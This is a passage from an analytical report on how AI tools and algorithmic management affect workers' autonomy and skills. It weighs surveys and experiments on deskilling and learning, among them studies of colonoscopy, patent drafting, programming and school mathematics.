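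Parker and Grote conclude that AI's effect on autonomy depends on the type of technology, workers' bargaining power and managers' choices. They compare two online platforms, MobileWorks and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, that paid people by the piece for very short digital tasks. Although software assigned the tasks at MobileWorks, people were largely free to decide when and how much they worked. People on Mechanical Turk had little flexibility because the pay was so low that they often had to work almost continually to earn enough.

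Skilled employees are more likely to benefit, because they are harder to replace and can demand better conditions. For low-paid workers, "flexibility" often means the employer can call them in at short notice.

### When a suggestion becomes the expected answer

An AI assistant can reduce people's autonomy even if no one forbids them to disagree with it. Suppose the benefits office introduces AI drafts. Checking and approving a draft takes six minutes, while rejecting it and deciding the case afresh takes 21. The manager wants to be generous and sets a quota of eight cases an hour, which allows seven and a half minutes for each.

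In a seven-hour day the official has to finish 56 cases. Approving all of them would take 336 minutes, leaving 84 minutes to spare. Each rejection takes an extra 15 minutes, so she has time to reject only five drafts a day, or about 9 per cent. If she disagrees with a sixth, she has to miss her quota, work late or approve it anyway. The manager meant the quota to control only her time, but it also limits how far she can act on her own judgement.

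She loses her method autonomy even earlier. Under this quota, she doesn't have time to decide most cases from the file before looking at the draft. Once nearly all decisions match the drafts, an official who departs from one stands out.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises a study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The study found that employees often had a good deal of discretion over how to use generative AI, and could choose not to use it when they didn't trust it. Employees doing the same job used it in very different ways. But some AI features came with software the companies already had, and nobody there chose whether to adopt them.

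Letting people adjust the output also seems to help. In a 2016 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Parker and Grote cite, people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts felt more in control, trusted the algorithm more, performed better and were more satisfied. For the benefits office, this suggests letting officials correct one paragraph of a draft without rejecting the whole draft, and basing the quota on how long cases take when officials make such corrections.

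### When software does the manager's job

Algorithmic management affects autonomy more directly. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate managers' tasks. Such software may draw up shifts, direct a warehouse worker to the next shelf, time her and rank her against her colleagues.

The OECD asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries which of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers their firms had. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm had at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. More than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more. In the four European countries, tools that instruct workers (69 per cent) or monitor them (67 per cent) were about twice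 as common as tools that evaluate them (35 per cent).

Other surveys produce much lower figures. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) compares the surveys and attributes the differences mainly to who answered and what they were asked.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | 36,644 workers | A computer program allocates tasks to 16% of EU workers and sets the schedules of 10%, at least to some extent |
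| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | 70,316 people in the EU | Automatic systems set the working time of 24% of workers, allocate tasks to 21% and set the work speed of 5% |
| OSH Pulse, 2025 | 28,220 workers | 27% of EU workers say their organisation allocates tasks, working time or shifts automatically |
| ESENER, 2024 | Over 41,000 workplaces | 9% allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically |
| OECD, 2024 | 6,047 managers | 79% of firms in four EU countries have at least one of 15 tools |

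The OECD's figure of 79 per cent of firms is so high partly because the managers it surveyed came from larger firms and its definition of a tool includes software that merely records working time. An electronic time clock takes away little autonomy, so the share of workers whose speed is set automatically, 5 per cent, is more relevant to autonomy than the share of firms with any tool.

AIM-WORK, a telephone survey by the European Commission's research centre, also shows which combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management go with less autonomy. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) groups workers by the systems they were subject to. About 7 per cent, mostly in sectors such as transport, logistics and mining, had software that tracked their location and directed their work. These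 workers reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility, as did the 2 per cent who were subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management. Another 9 per cent, often in finance and insurance, had software that monitored their activity and evaluated their performance, but their working conditions were not significantly worse.

A likely explanation is that workers who are scored at the end of the month can still choose how to do their work, while those told each next step by a device cannot. But these correlations come from a single point in time, and lorry drivers and warehouse staff may have had less freedom than insurance clerks long before the software arrived. Taken separately, automatic direction and automatic evaluation were each associated with less autonomy, though Riso and colleagues describe these links as mild.

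Case studies often find larger effects, especially in warehouses, where handheld scanners guide people minute by minute. Riso and colleagues describe research at Amazon in which warehouse workers regain a little control through "tricks", such as printing barcodes and scanning those instead of fetching the items. The tricks give workers some relief, but the system stays in place because the tricks also keep measured productivity high.

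Researchers tend to study workplaces where control is tightest, which may explain part of the gap between the cases and the surveys. One study, however, compared four warehouses in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands that belonged to the same logistics firm and used the same management system, with standard procedures and real-time performance tracking. The system sharply reduced workers' discretion, except at sites with strong unions or works councils. Four sites is a small sample, but the comparison supports Parker and Grote's argument rather well because the firm and its system were the same.

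*The perils of algorithmic management for work design* (Parent-Rocheleau, 2025) reviews how algorithmic management affects people's tasks, their use of knowledge, their social contact and the demands on them. It reports that research so far has mainly found that automating management harms workers, but holds that organisations' choices and regulation also shape the result. Tight control is common on platforms that arrange online work. In a survey used in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, 43 per cent of workers on such platforms worked under a combination of close surveillance, game-like incentives, little say over tasks and penalties for poor performance.

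Managers seem to gain autonomy. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of those using the tools said that their decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy to make them. Software that shows a shift manager which workers are slow, and lets her reassign them immediately, gives her more control. The workers she reassigns may have less control as a result, but a survey of managers can't measure that. Nearly two thirds of the managers had at least one concern about the tools. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

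### Does the work still reward effort?

Autonomy matters partly because people who control their work tend to care more about how it turns out. AI may weaken that link even when people remain free to work as they like. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists each illustrate two passages from novels. The artists had up to 150 minutes per picture and could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. For the second picture, 168 could choose to use an AI image generator, while a randomly chosen control group of 51 again worked without it. Experts who didn't know who had used AI scored snapshots of the work taken every 15 minutes.

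Illustrators reached an average score of 53 within 15 minutes with AI, compared with an hour without it. Further work with AI added little, and by the 60th minute the gains were indistinguishable from zero, whereas pictures made without AI kept improving until about the 120th minute. Access to AI cut the average time spent by 24 minutes, and many illustrators who had it stopped after about an hour. Average quality rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

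Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, and stress that 36 per cent of illustrators produced a worse picture with AI than without. That share is weak evidence of harm, because about half of any group would probably score lower on a second picture even if nothing had changed. The study measured when people stopped, and "motivation" is a strong word for that. Illustrators were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, about equally so with and without AI. They seem to have remained as willing to work for a better picture, but AI reduced how much another 15 minutes could improve it.

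These illustrators had full autonomy over their timing and used it to finish early. An employer who saw the same curve would probably plan for 60 minutes per picture, and an illustrator whose idea needed two hours would then have to ask for more time.

In experiments that Wu and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, people who did one task with generative AI and then a different one alone reported less interest in the second task and more boredom. This matters for jobs that mix the two kinds of work, such as that of an official who approves AI-written drafts in the morning and decides unusual cases herself in the afternoon. The experiments were short, so they cannot show whether people get used to the change over months.

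### Is supervising AI more autonomy or less?

In the companies that Armstrong and Shah describe, generative AI moved people from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, went from talking to customers to overseeing customers' conversations with a bot. The researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

People have long supervised machines, and these jobs vary greatly. Operators in nuclear power stations have interesting, well-paid and intense jobs. People who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill the posts. Armstrong and Shah see the same range emerging around generative AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled work interpreting information and finding out what went wrong. They conclude that employers determine which kind of work people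 get.

Armstrong and Shah studied mostly big, established firms, which change slowly, and those firms began to discuss AI agents only near the end of the research. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software.) Armstrong and Shah considered agents an incremental change for these firms. More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. For non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week.

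*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rather than doing the work itself rose from 10 to 22 per cent. One employee described constant pressure to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

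Taking the three kinds of autonomy separately gives a clearer answer than asking about supervision as a whole:

- **Decisions.** A person who chooses the goals and judges the results has gained influence, because she can now start projects that she could never have carried out alone. A person who only answers the agents' requests for approval has gained almost none.
- **Methods.** She gives up most of the detailed choices, such as how to phrase a letter or structure a program. She gains a new choice, which is how to divide and check the agents' work.
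- **Timing.** With six agents that each need an answer every half hour, she would face a question every five minutes on average. The agents can wait, and at Anthropic they mostly do, so her freedom depends on whether her manager minds.

Frequent requests may also tire supervisors. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports on a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention if they have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly. An organisation could let agents handle routine steps within agreed limits and hold their remaining questions until fixed times of day. Supervisors would regain some autonomy over the timing of their work, but the agents would be slower.

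Anthropic is an unusual employer and sells the product it studied, so its figures show what can happen when a company uses agents very heavily, not what is typical. Its hiring managers now put more weight on applicants' autonomy and judgement, but selecting people for these qualities doesn't guarantee that the job will let them use either.

### Many people want to hand over routine work

Many employees don't think they lose something whenever AI takes over a task. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks from their own jobs. After considering how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job, workers rated how much they would want an AI to do the task completely for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

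Workers' average rating of automation was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. In responses that rated automation at 3 or higher, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69 per cent). Workers also cited repetitive tasks and the hope of better quality (47 per cent each), and stress (about 26 per cent). A rule against automating any task would leave these workers with work they would rather not do.

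The enthusiasm has limits, though, since the midpoint of the scale means "moderately" and only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or more. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 per cent did not trust the AI to be accurate or reliable, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent were concerned that AI lacks human qualities. The last group's worries included losing creative control and the power to decide.

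Shao and colleagues also measured how much human involvement workers wanted by asking how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively. The scale ran from tasks that AI handles alone to tasks that need a person throughout. An equal partnership was the most common answer in 45.2 per cent of occupations, and workers generally chose more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. These answers are limited evidence of what workers want, because a worker who doubted the AI's ability would choose a high level even if she'd happily be rid of the task.

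Workers can want to hand over a task and still want autonomy, because choosing what to delegate is itself a decision about how to work. Armstrong and Shah found that some companies met resistance when they aimed AI at tasks people enjoyed. They suggest starting with chores that both companies and workers want to be rid of, which the people who do them can usually identify best.

Workers in Shao's survey hoped to gain time for better work, but whether they get it depends on who controls the hours saved. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at companies that use Claude. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that, among the uses with a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut its costs and only 7 per cent benefited employees directly. Some managers used AI-generated reports on workload and errors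 to question staff as soon as they slowed down. At one company, an executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours saved each week walking their dogs.

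## Do people gain or lose skills when they work with AI?

When AI saves employees ten hours a week, they spend ten fewer hours doing the work themselves. Some of that work had probably taught them nothing for years, but some of it maintained their skills or would have helped a newer colleague develop them. The organisation also needs employees to have those skills if they are to check the AI's work.

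### Good results can hide a lost skill

A person's own ability can decline a lot before her results with AI get worse. In an invented example, the benefits office's AI is right on 95 per cent of applications. The last row uses the accuracy-with-advice formula from the section on dividing tasks.

| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are right without AI | 80% | 60% |
| They accept correct advice when they would have been wrong | 70% | 95% |
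| They follow wrong advice when they would have been right | 30% | 60% |
| Officials are right with AI | 92.1% | 94.3% |

The officials have become much worse at deciding cases. They also accept the AI's advice more readily, and since that advice is nearly always right, the office's results improve. Their manager will notice the loss of skill only when the AI is down for a day or gets a new kind of case wrong.

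*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a similar result from a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Access to ChatGPT raised pupils' grades on mathematics exercises by 48 per cent, but lowered their grades by 17 per cent in an exam taken without it.

A study of skill has to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without AI. It also needs a comparison group of similar people who worked without AI. Otherwise researchers cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of ordinary experience, harder cases or a new manager. The test should come some time after the work, since people may remember an explanation for an hour and forget it within a week. Few studies meet all these conditions.

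### Losing a skill and never gaining one

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. One example comes from ordinary accounting software. In 2018, the information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the accountants had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. One group of accountants cannot show how common such losses are, but it is hard to think of an explanation for this one other than lack of practice.

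Some skills seem to fade faster than others. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but did more damage to their awareness of the situation and their ability to work out what had failed and what to do next.

Never-skilling happens when people don't learn a skill because AI does the tasks they would have learned it from. Other technology can have the same effect. Yao cites Matthew Beane's study of surgical robots, which let the expert surgeon control the operation from a console. Trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn.

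An organisation can detect deskilling by testing the same people again after a few years. Never-skilling is harder to detect, because a junior official who never learned to decide cases has no better earlier result to compare with. Her results may even improve every year, but more slowly than they would have without AI. To find that out, the office has to compare her with juniors who learned without AI, which is no longer possible once everybody uses it.

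*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that the loss of skill could reach senior roles, because chief clinicians, judges and senior officials acquired their judgement through years of demanding work. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people become skilled by attempting, failing and revising, so work of professional quality may hide that its author did none of this. Both are arguments about how people learn, which experiments can test.

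### Learning a new programming tool

In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The engineers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent (p = 0.01). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI that programs.

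The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that they learned from resolving these themselves. If so, how long people persist with a problem would matter. Liu and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited in Human-AI Coevolution, report that AI assistance makes people less persistent and worse at working on their own.

Scores varied widely within the AI group, depending on how people used the assistant:

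| Use of the AI | Engineers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| They asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It found and fixed their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| It wrote code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
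| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve engineers in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than those who had no AI, and took no longer. So using AI does not have to prevent learning. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts might have done well anyway. The group with the best score also had only two members.

The engineers took the quiz minutes after the task, so the results don't show what they would have known a month later. Shen and Tamkin had told them about the quiz in advance but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Employers who set tight deadlines create similar time pressure, usually without telling workers that they will be tested.

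### Colonoscopies without the AI

The programmers were learning something new. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied people who already had the skill, 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that analyses the live image and flags possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors had the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The figures come from Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*

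| | Colonoscopies | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points. If every colonoscopy counts as an independent observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the results come from only 19 doctors.

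Margondai and colleagues summarise the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. And neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly, as one would expect if the doctors had really become worse. (With so few patients, though, a real fall in these could have gone undetected.)

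The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction. The doctors may have become worse, with AI making up for only part of the decline, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also have lowered both rates. Random assignment by date makes the days with and without AI comparable, but comparing them doesn't show whether the doctors had changed since the previous autumn. The 2.9-point difference between the two kinds of day is also small enough to be due to chance.

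These doctors also still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. If the fall is real, a lapse of attention seems more likely than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to the system flagging suspicious spots may look less carefully when it is off. The researchers suggest, according to Lenharo, that doctors can become less motivated and less focused without the AI. If so, a refresher course would not help much, because the doctors still know what an adenoma looks like.

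The result justifies concern but is not good evidence that AI causes deskilling. Good evidence would require a study that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a long period and then tested both groups unaided. In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77 per cent of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Support agents during an outage

Some people have kept part of what they gained with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software firm, who received an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* reports that productivity rose by 34 per cent among novice and low-skilled agents. According to Yao, when the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before receiving it.

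Agents remained faster than they had been before using the assistant, even when its suggestions stopped, which suggests they had not only been copying them. They had probably learned good answers by seeing them many times. Because agents also get faster with experience, comparing them with their own past would not show whether the assistant had caused the improvement. But the firm introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues could compare users with agents who did not have it yet.

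The data are from before the release of ChatGPT, and the assistant was weak by the standards of 2026. It suggested a reply to one message at a time, and the employee read it, decided whether it fitted and continued the conversation. A current AI agent can deal with the customer's whole problem while the employee waits. The employee would see far fewer of the steps, so the finding may not apply to work with current AI agents.

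People can also learn from AI examples when they write. In experiments by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, although they put in less effort. Just seeing an AI-written cover letter helped as much. A cover letter is short and has a fixed form, and nearly everything that makes one good is visible on the page, whereas working code does not show the errors its author avoided.

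### Patent lawyers after three months

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an unaided test after the lawyers had used AI in their daily work for about three months. Lawyers normally need years under a senior colleague to learn to write patent claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. The researchers randomly chose 90 of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms to receive a drafting assistant that Google had not yet released. It could rewrite or insert passages, comment on a text from the viewpoint of an editor or expert, and search for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept using their usual legal tools.

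*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the tests. After 10 and 90 days, the lawyers drafted parts of a patent for a fictional invention, and those with the AI assistant could use it. After 90 days, all of them also had to correct a draft full of mistakes without AI. Mistakes in such drafts include what patent lawyers call "patent profanity", words like "must" or "essential" that narrow the protection unnecessarily. Two lawyers from an outside firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had the assistant.

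| Test | Advantage of the lawyers with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days, with AI | 0.34 standard deviations |
| Drafting after 90 days, with AI | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft after 90 days, without AI | 0.32 |
| – lawyers with at least seven years' experience | 0.45 |
| – lawyers with less experience | No average gain |

An advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would move a typical lawyer up by about 10 percentile points. The overall figure for the unaided test comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

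Junior lawyers improved more than senior ones when they drafted with AI, but had no average advantage when they later worked without it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already had a foundation could build on it. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, more of the juniors scored high and more scored low than in the comparison group. The researchers take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

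This reading depends on very few people. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, 17 with the assistant and 7 without. If scores varied about equally in both groups, a difference between groups of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, and the experiment might well have missed it. With 7 people, it is also hard to say how widely the scores of juniors without AI normally spread. The result for seniors is based on 67 lawyers and a standard error of about 0.26, so it is better supported, though far from certain. (These are rough calculations from the group sizes, and a full analysis can be more precise.)

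About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the unaided test, but the share was nearly the same in both groups, so this probably did not create the difference between them. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan registered before the results, allowed for up to 350 participants and had them correct drafts in both rounds. In the actual experiment, they corrected drafts only at the end, so nobody knows how well the two groups of juniors did this at the start.

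The content of the test may explain part of the seniors' gain. Lawyers with the assistant had spent three months checking machine-written patent text for problems, and the flawed draft in the test was also machine-written. They had practised a task very close to the test, while their colleagues had not. The skill they gained is useful and is the one a reviewer needs. But neither group had to draft a patent without AI, so the experiment does not show whether the lawyers with the assistant had become worse at that.

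Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the study, paid its direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors. The law firms also draft patents for Google. For these reasons, it would be good for somebody else to repeat the study. However, a company selling AI would not have hoped for the finding about juniors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, sensibly concludes that firms should measure the quality of current documents separately from the development of future reviewers.

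### Years of practice

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming exercises and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of its use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

After the release of ChatGPT, most users who practised in this style improved a little more slowly. Users whose style was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. There was no clear link between style and improvement among users who had reached one of two elite competitions, both of which ban AI in the qualifying rounds and the finals. At one of these competitions, competitors who had started programming on the site in the AI era and then shifted further towards this style were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055).

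Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that mainly the second group gets through qualifying rounds held without AI. This fits the split among the junior lawyers. But people who are getting better at programming also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the measure may partly reflect skill itself.

Older tools have been studied for longer, and many of the results are encouraging. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mainly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, and players still had to find their own moves. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They hypothesise that generative AI might have different effects because it can take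 over the thinking that goes into an answer, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation. But older tools can do harm too, as the accountants' software did.

### Why do the results conflict?

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

| People | Time with AI or software | What it did for them | Test without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | More than ten years | Carried out routine tasks | The same tasks | They had forgotten several |
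| Experienced endoscopists | Three months, on some days | Flagged possible adenomas | The same task | Lower detection, cause disputed |
| Mostly junior programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Wrote or explained code | Quiz on the new library | Worse on average, but not for all |
| Support agents | In daily work until the outage | Suggested replies | The same task | Faster than before AI |
| Senior patent lawyers | Three months | Drafted and criticised text | Correcting a flawed draft | Better |
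| Junior patent lawyers | Three months | Drafted and criticised text | Correcting a flawed draft | No average gain, few people |

Study length alone explains little, since programmers did worse after half an hour and senior lawyers did better after three months, but it does affect what a study can detect. People can fail to learn something in half an hour, while an established skill probably takes much longer to fade. The short experiments are therefore better evidence about never-skilling, and only the accountants had been away from a task long enough for a clear case of deskilling.

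Experience seems to help when people learn by judging the AI's output. A senior lawyer who sees a bad claim in a draft knows why it is bad and gets practice by correcting it. A junior may accept the same claim and learn nothing, or learn the mistake. But experience did not protect the endoscopists, if their decline was real, and inexperience did not stop the support agents from learning, perhaps because a good reply to a customer is easy to recognise and reuse. The professions may differ mainly in how much a beginner can learn from a good example.

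The way people use AI explains more of the pattern than either of these. People seem to keep or improve the skills they still use when working with AI, and to lose or never learn the skills for the work it does for them. The lawyers kept reviewing, and at least the senior ones got better at it. The support agents still chose the replies. The accountants no longer did their routine tasks, and the programmers who left the errors to the AI scored lowest. The people who learned from an AI-written cover letter are an exception, since the AI had done the writing. This explanation was also proposed after the results were known, and hardly any of these studies randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI. The next section covers experiments that do.

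In the benefits office, an experienced official who corrects AI drafts all day may well get better at spotting faulty drafts, but she will probably become slower and less confident when deciding a case from the file alone. A new colleague who starts with the same drafts is at greater risk, because she has not decided enough cases to know what a good decision looks like.

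## How can work with AI be arranged so that people learn?

New officials learn to decide benefit applications mostly by deciding them. Before the AI arrived, a newcomer would read a file and draft a decision, and an experienced colleague would mark it up for her to revise. She attempted work slightly beyond what she could already do, got feedback on it, and had access to somebody who knew the work better. People need all three to learn a job. Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, adds that learners must make mistakes and recover from them with limited help. Companies rarely fund or manage this kind of learning, although most depend on it. Beane cites a 2011 survey in which only one in five workers had learned a new job skill through formal training in the previous five years.

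When AI writes a draft, newcomers don't get to practise writing it themselves. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline argues that a junior lawyer who drafts a memo has to organise what she knows, notice the gaps and commit to a position, while a reviewer works on material that somebody else has already structured. Cline concludes that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft at all. The argument rests on theories of learning, and experiments support only part of it.

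### How trainee surgeons lost their practice

An organisation can take away people's chance to attempt a task without anyone deciding to. Beane spent two years comparing how trainees learned open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others. An open operation usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon has to let the trainee take part. With the robot, the surgeon can do everything alone. Beane describes a trainee who led an open prostate operation but, six months later, would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic one. If she slipped, the surgeon could tap a screen and take back control in front of the whole team. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes his estimate that trainees got ten to twenty times less practice.

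Surgeons had good reasons to give trainees little of the robotic surgery to do, because trainees are slower and make more mistakes. In open surgery, trainees had got practice only because the surgeon needed a second pair of hands. The hospitals kept their training posts and approved teaching methods, and trainees still finished with a licence to use the robot, but many lacked important skills.

Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) found that only a minority of trainees became competent in robotic surgery. This minority specialised in it early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated with little supervision although the rules required more. Nobody forbade or punished this, but it produced narrowly specialised surgeons and too few experts. The study relies on observation and interviews, so it is better evidence of how trainees lost chances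 to practise than of how much skill they lost.

The same could easily happen in the benefits office. An experienced official who has AI drafts no longer needs a junior to prepare difficult cases, and saves time by handling them alone.

### Hints or answers?

An organisation that lets learners use AI can choose what kind of help the AI gives them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of help in the school experiment mentioned in the previous section, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the details. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes at a Turkish school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only their textbooks and notes, while another could also use a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had an AI tutor which, according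 to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. All the pupils later took an exam without AI.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Grades in practice | Grades in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Pupils used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch", in the researchers' word, and then did worse on their own. The tutor largely prevented this harm. But Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that it did not make pupils measurably better at mathematics, even though it more than doubled their practice grades. The tutor differed from the chatbot in both the teachers' input and the hints, so the experiment cannot show which protected the pupils.

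### Learning from a finished answer

People can sometimes learn even when AI gives them the answer, as those who saw AI-written cover letters in the previous section did. They took part in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a set of three online experiments with more than 7,000 adults. Participants had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, practised in different ways by improving a badly written cover letter, and then improved a new letter without AI. The AI tool revised letters according to the same five principles.

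| Way of practising | Compared with | Advantage in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI tool | No practice | 0.47 standard deviations |
| With the AI tool | Practising alone | 0.38 |
| With the AI tool | Searching Google for tips and examples | 0.46 |
| With the AI tool | Feedback from professional editors | 0.20 |
| Only reading an AI-revised letter | Practising alone | 0.37 |

In the two experiments that retested people a day later, the advantage over practising alone was about as large as before. People who had practised alone did no better the next day than those who had not practised. They seem to have learned very little from attempting the task without anything to compare their attempt with.

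There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so the test favoured people who had picked up the tool's style. When human judges read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they chose applicants 54 per cent of the time if they had practised with AI and 50 per cent if they had practised alone. The judges saw no difference between people who had practised with AI and those who had feedback from editors. The practice also lasted only about four minutes.

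Lira and colleagues doubt that examples teach as much in mathematics or programming as in writing, which would explain why their results differ from those of Bastani and colleagues. Examples may also teach only part of the work of deciding benefits claims. A newcomer can learn from a good letter how to explain a refusal clearly, but not which documents the official doubted, or why.

### Explanations or text?

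Most employees have a general chatbot and use it as they please. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied this kind of use with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned them to sessions that either allowed or banned AI, then tested all of them without AI, immediately and about a week later.

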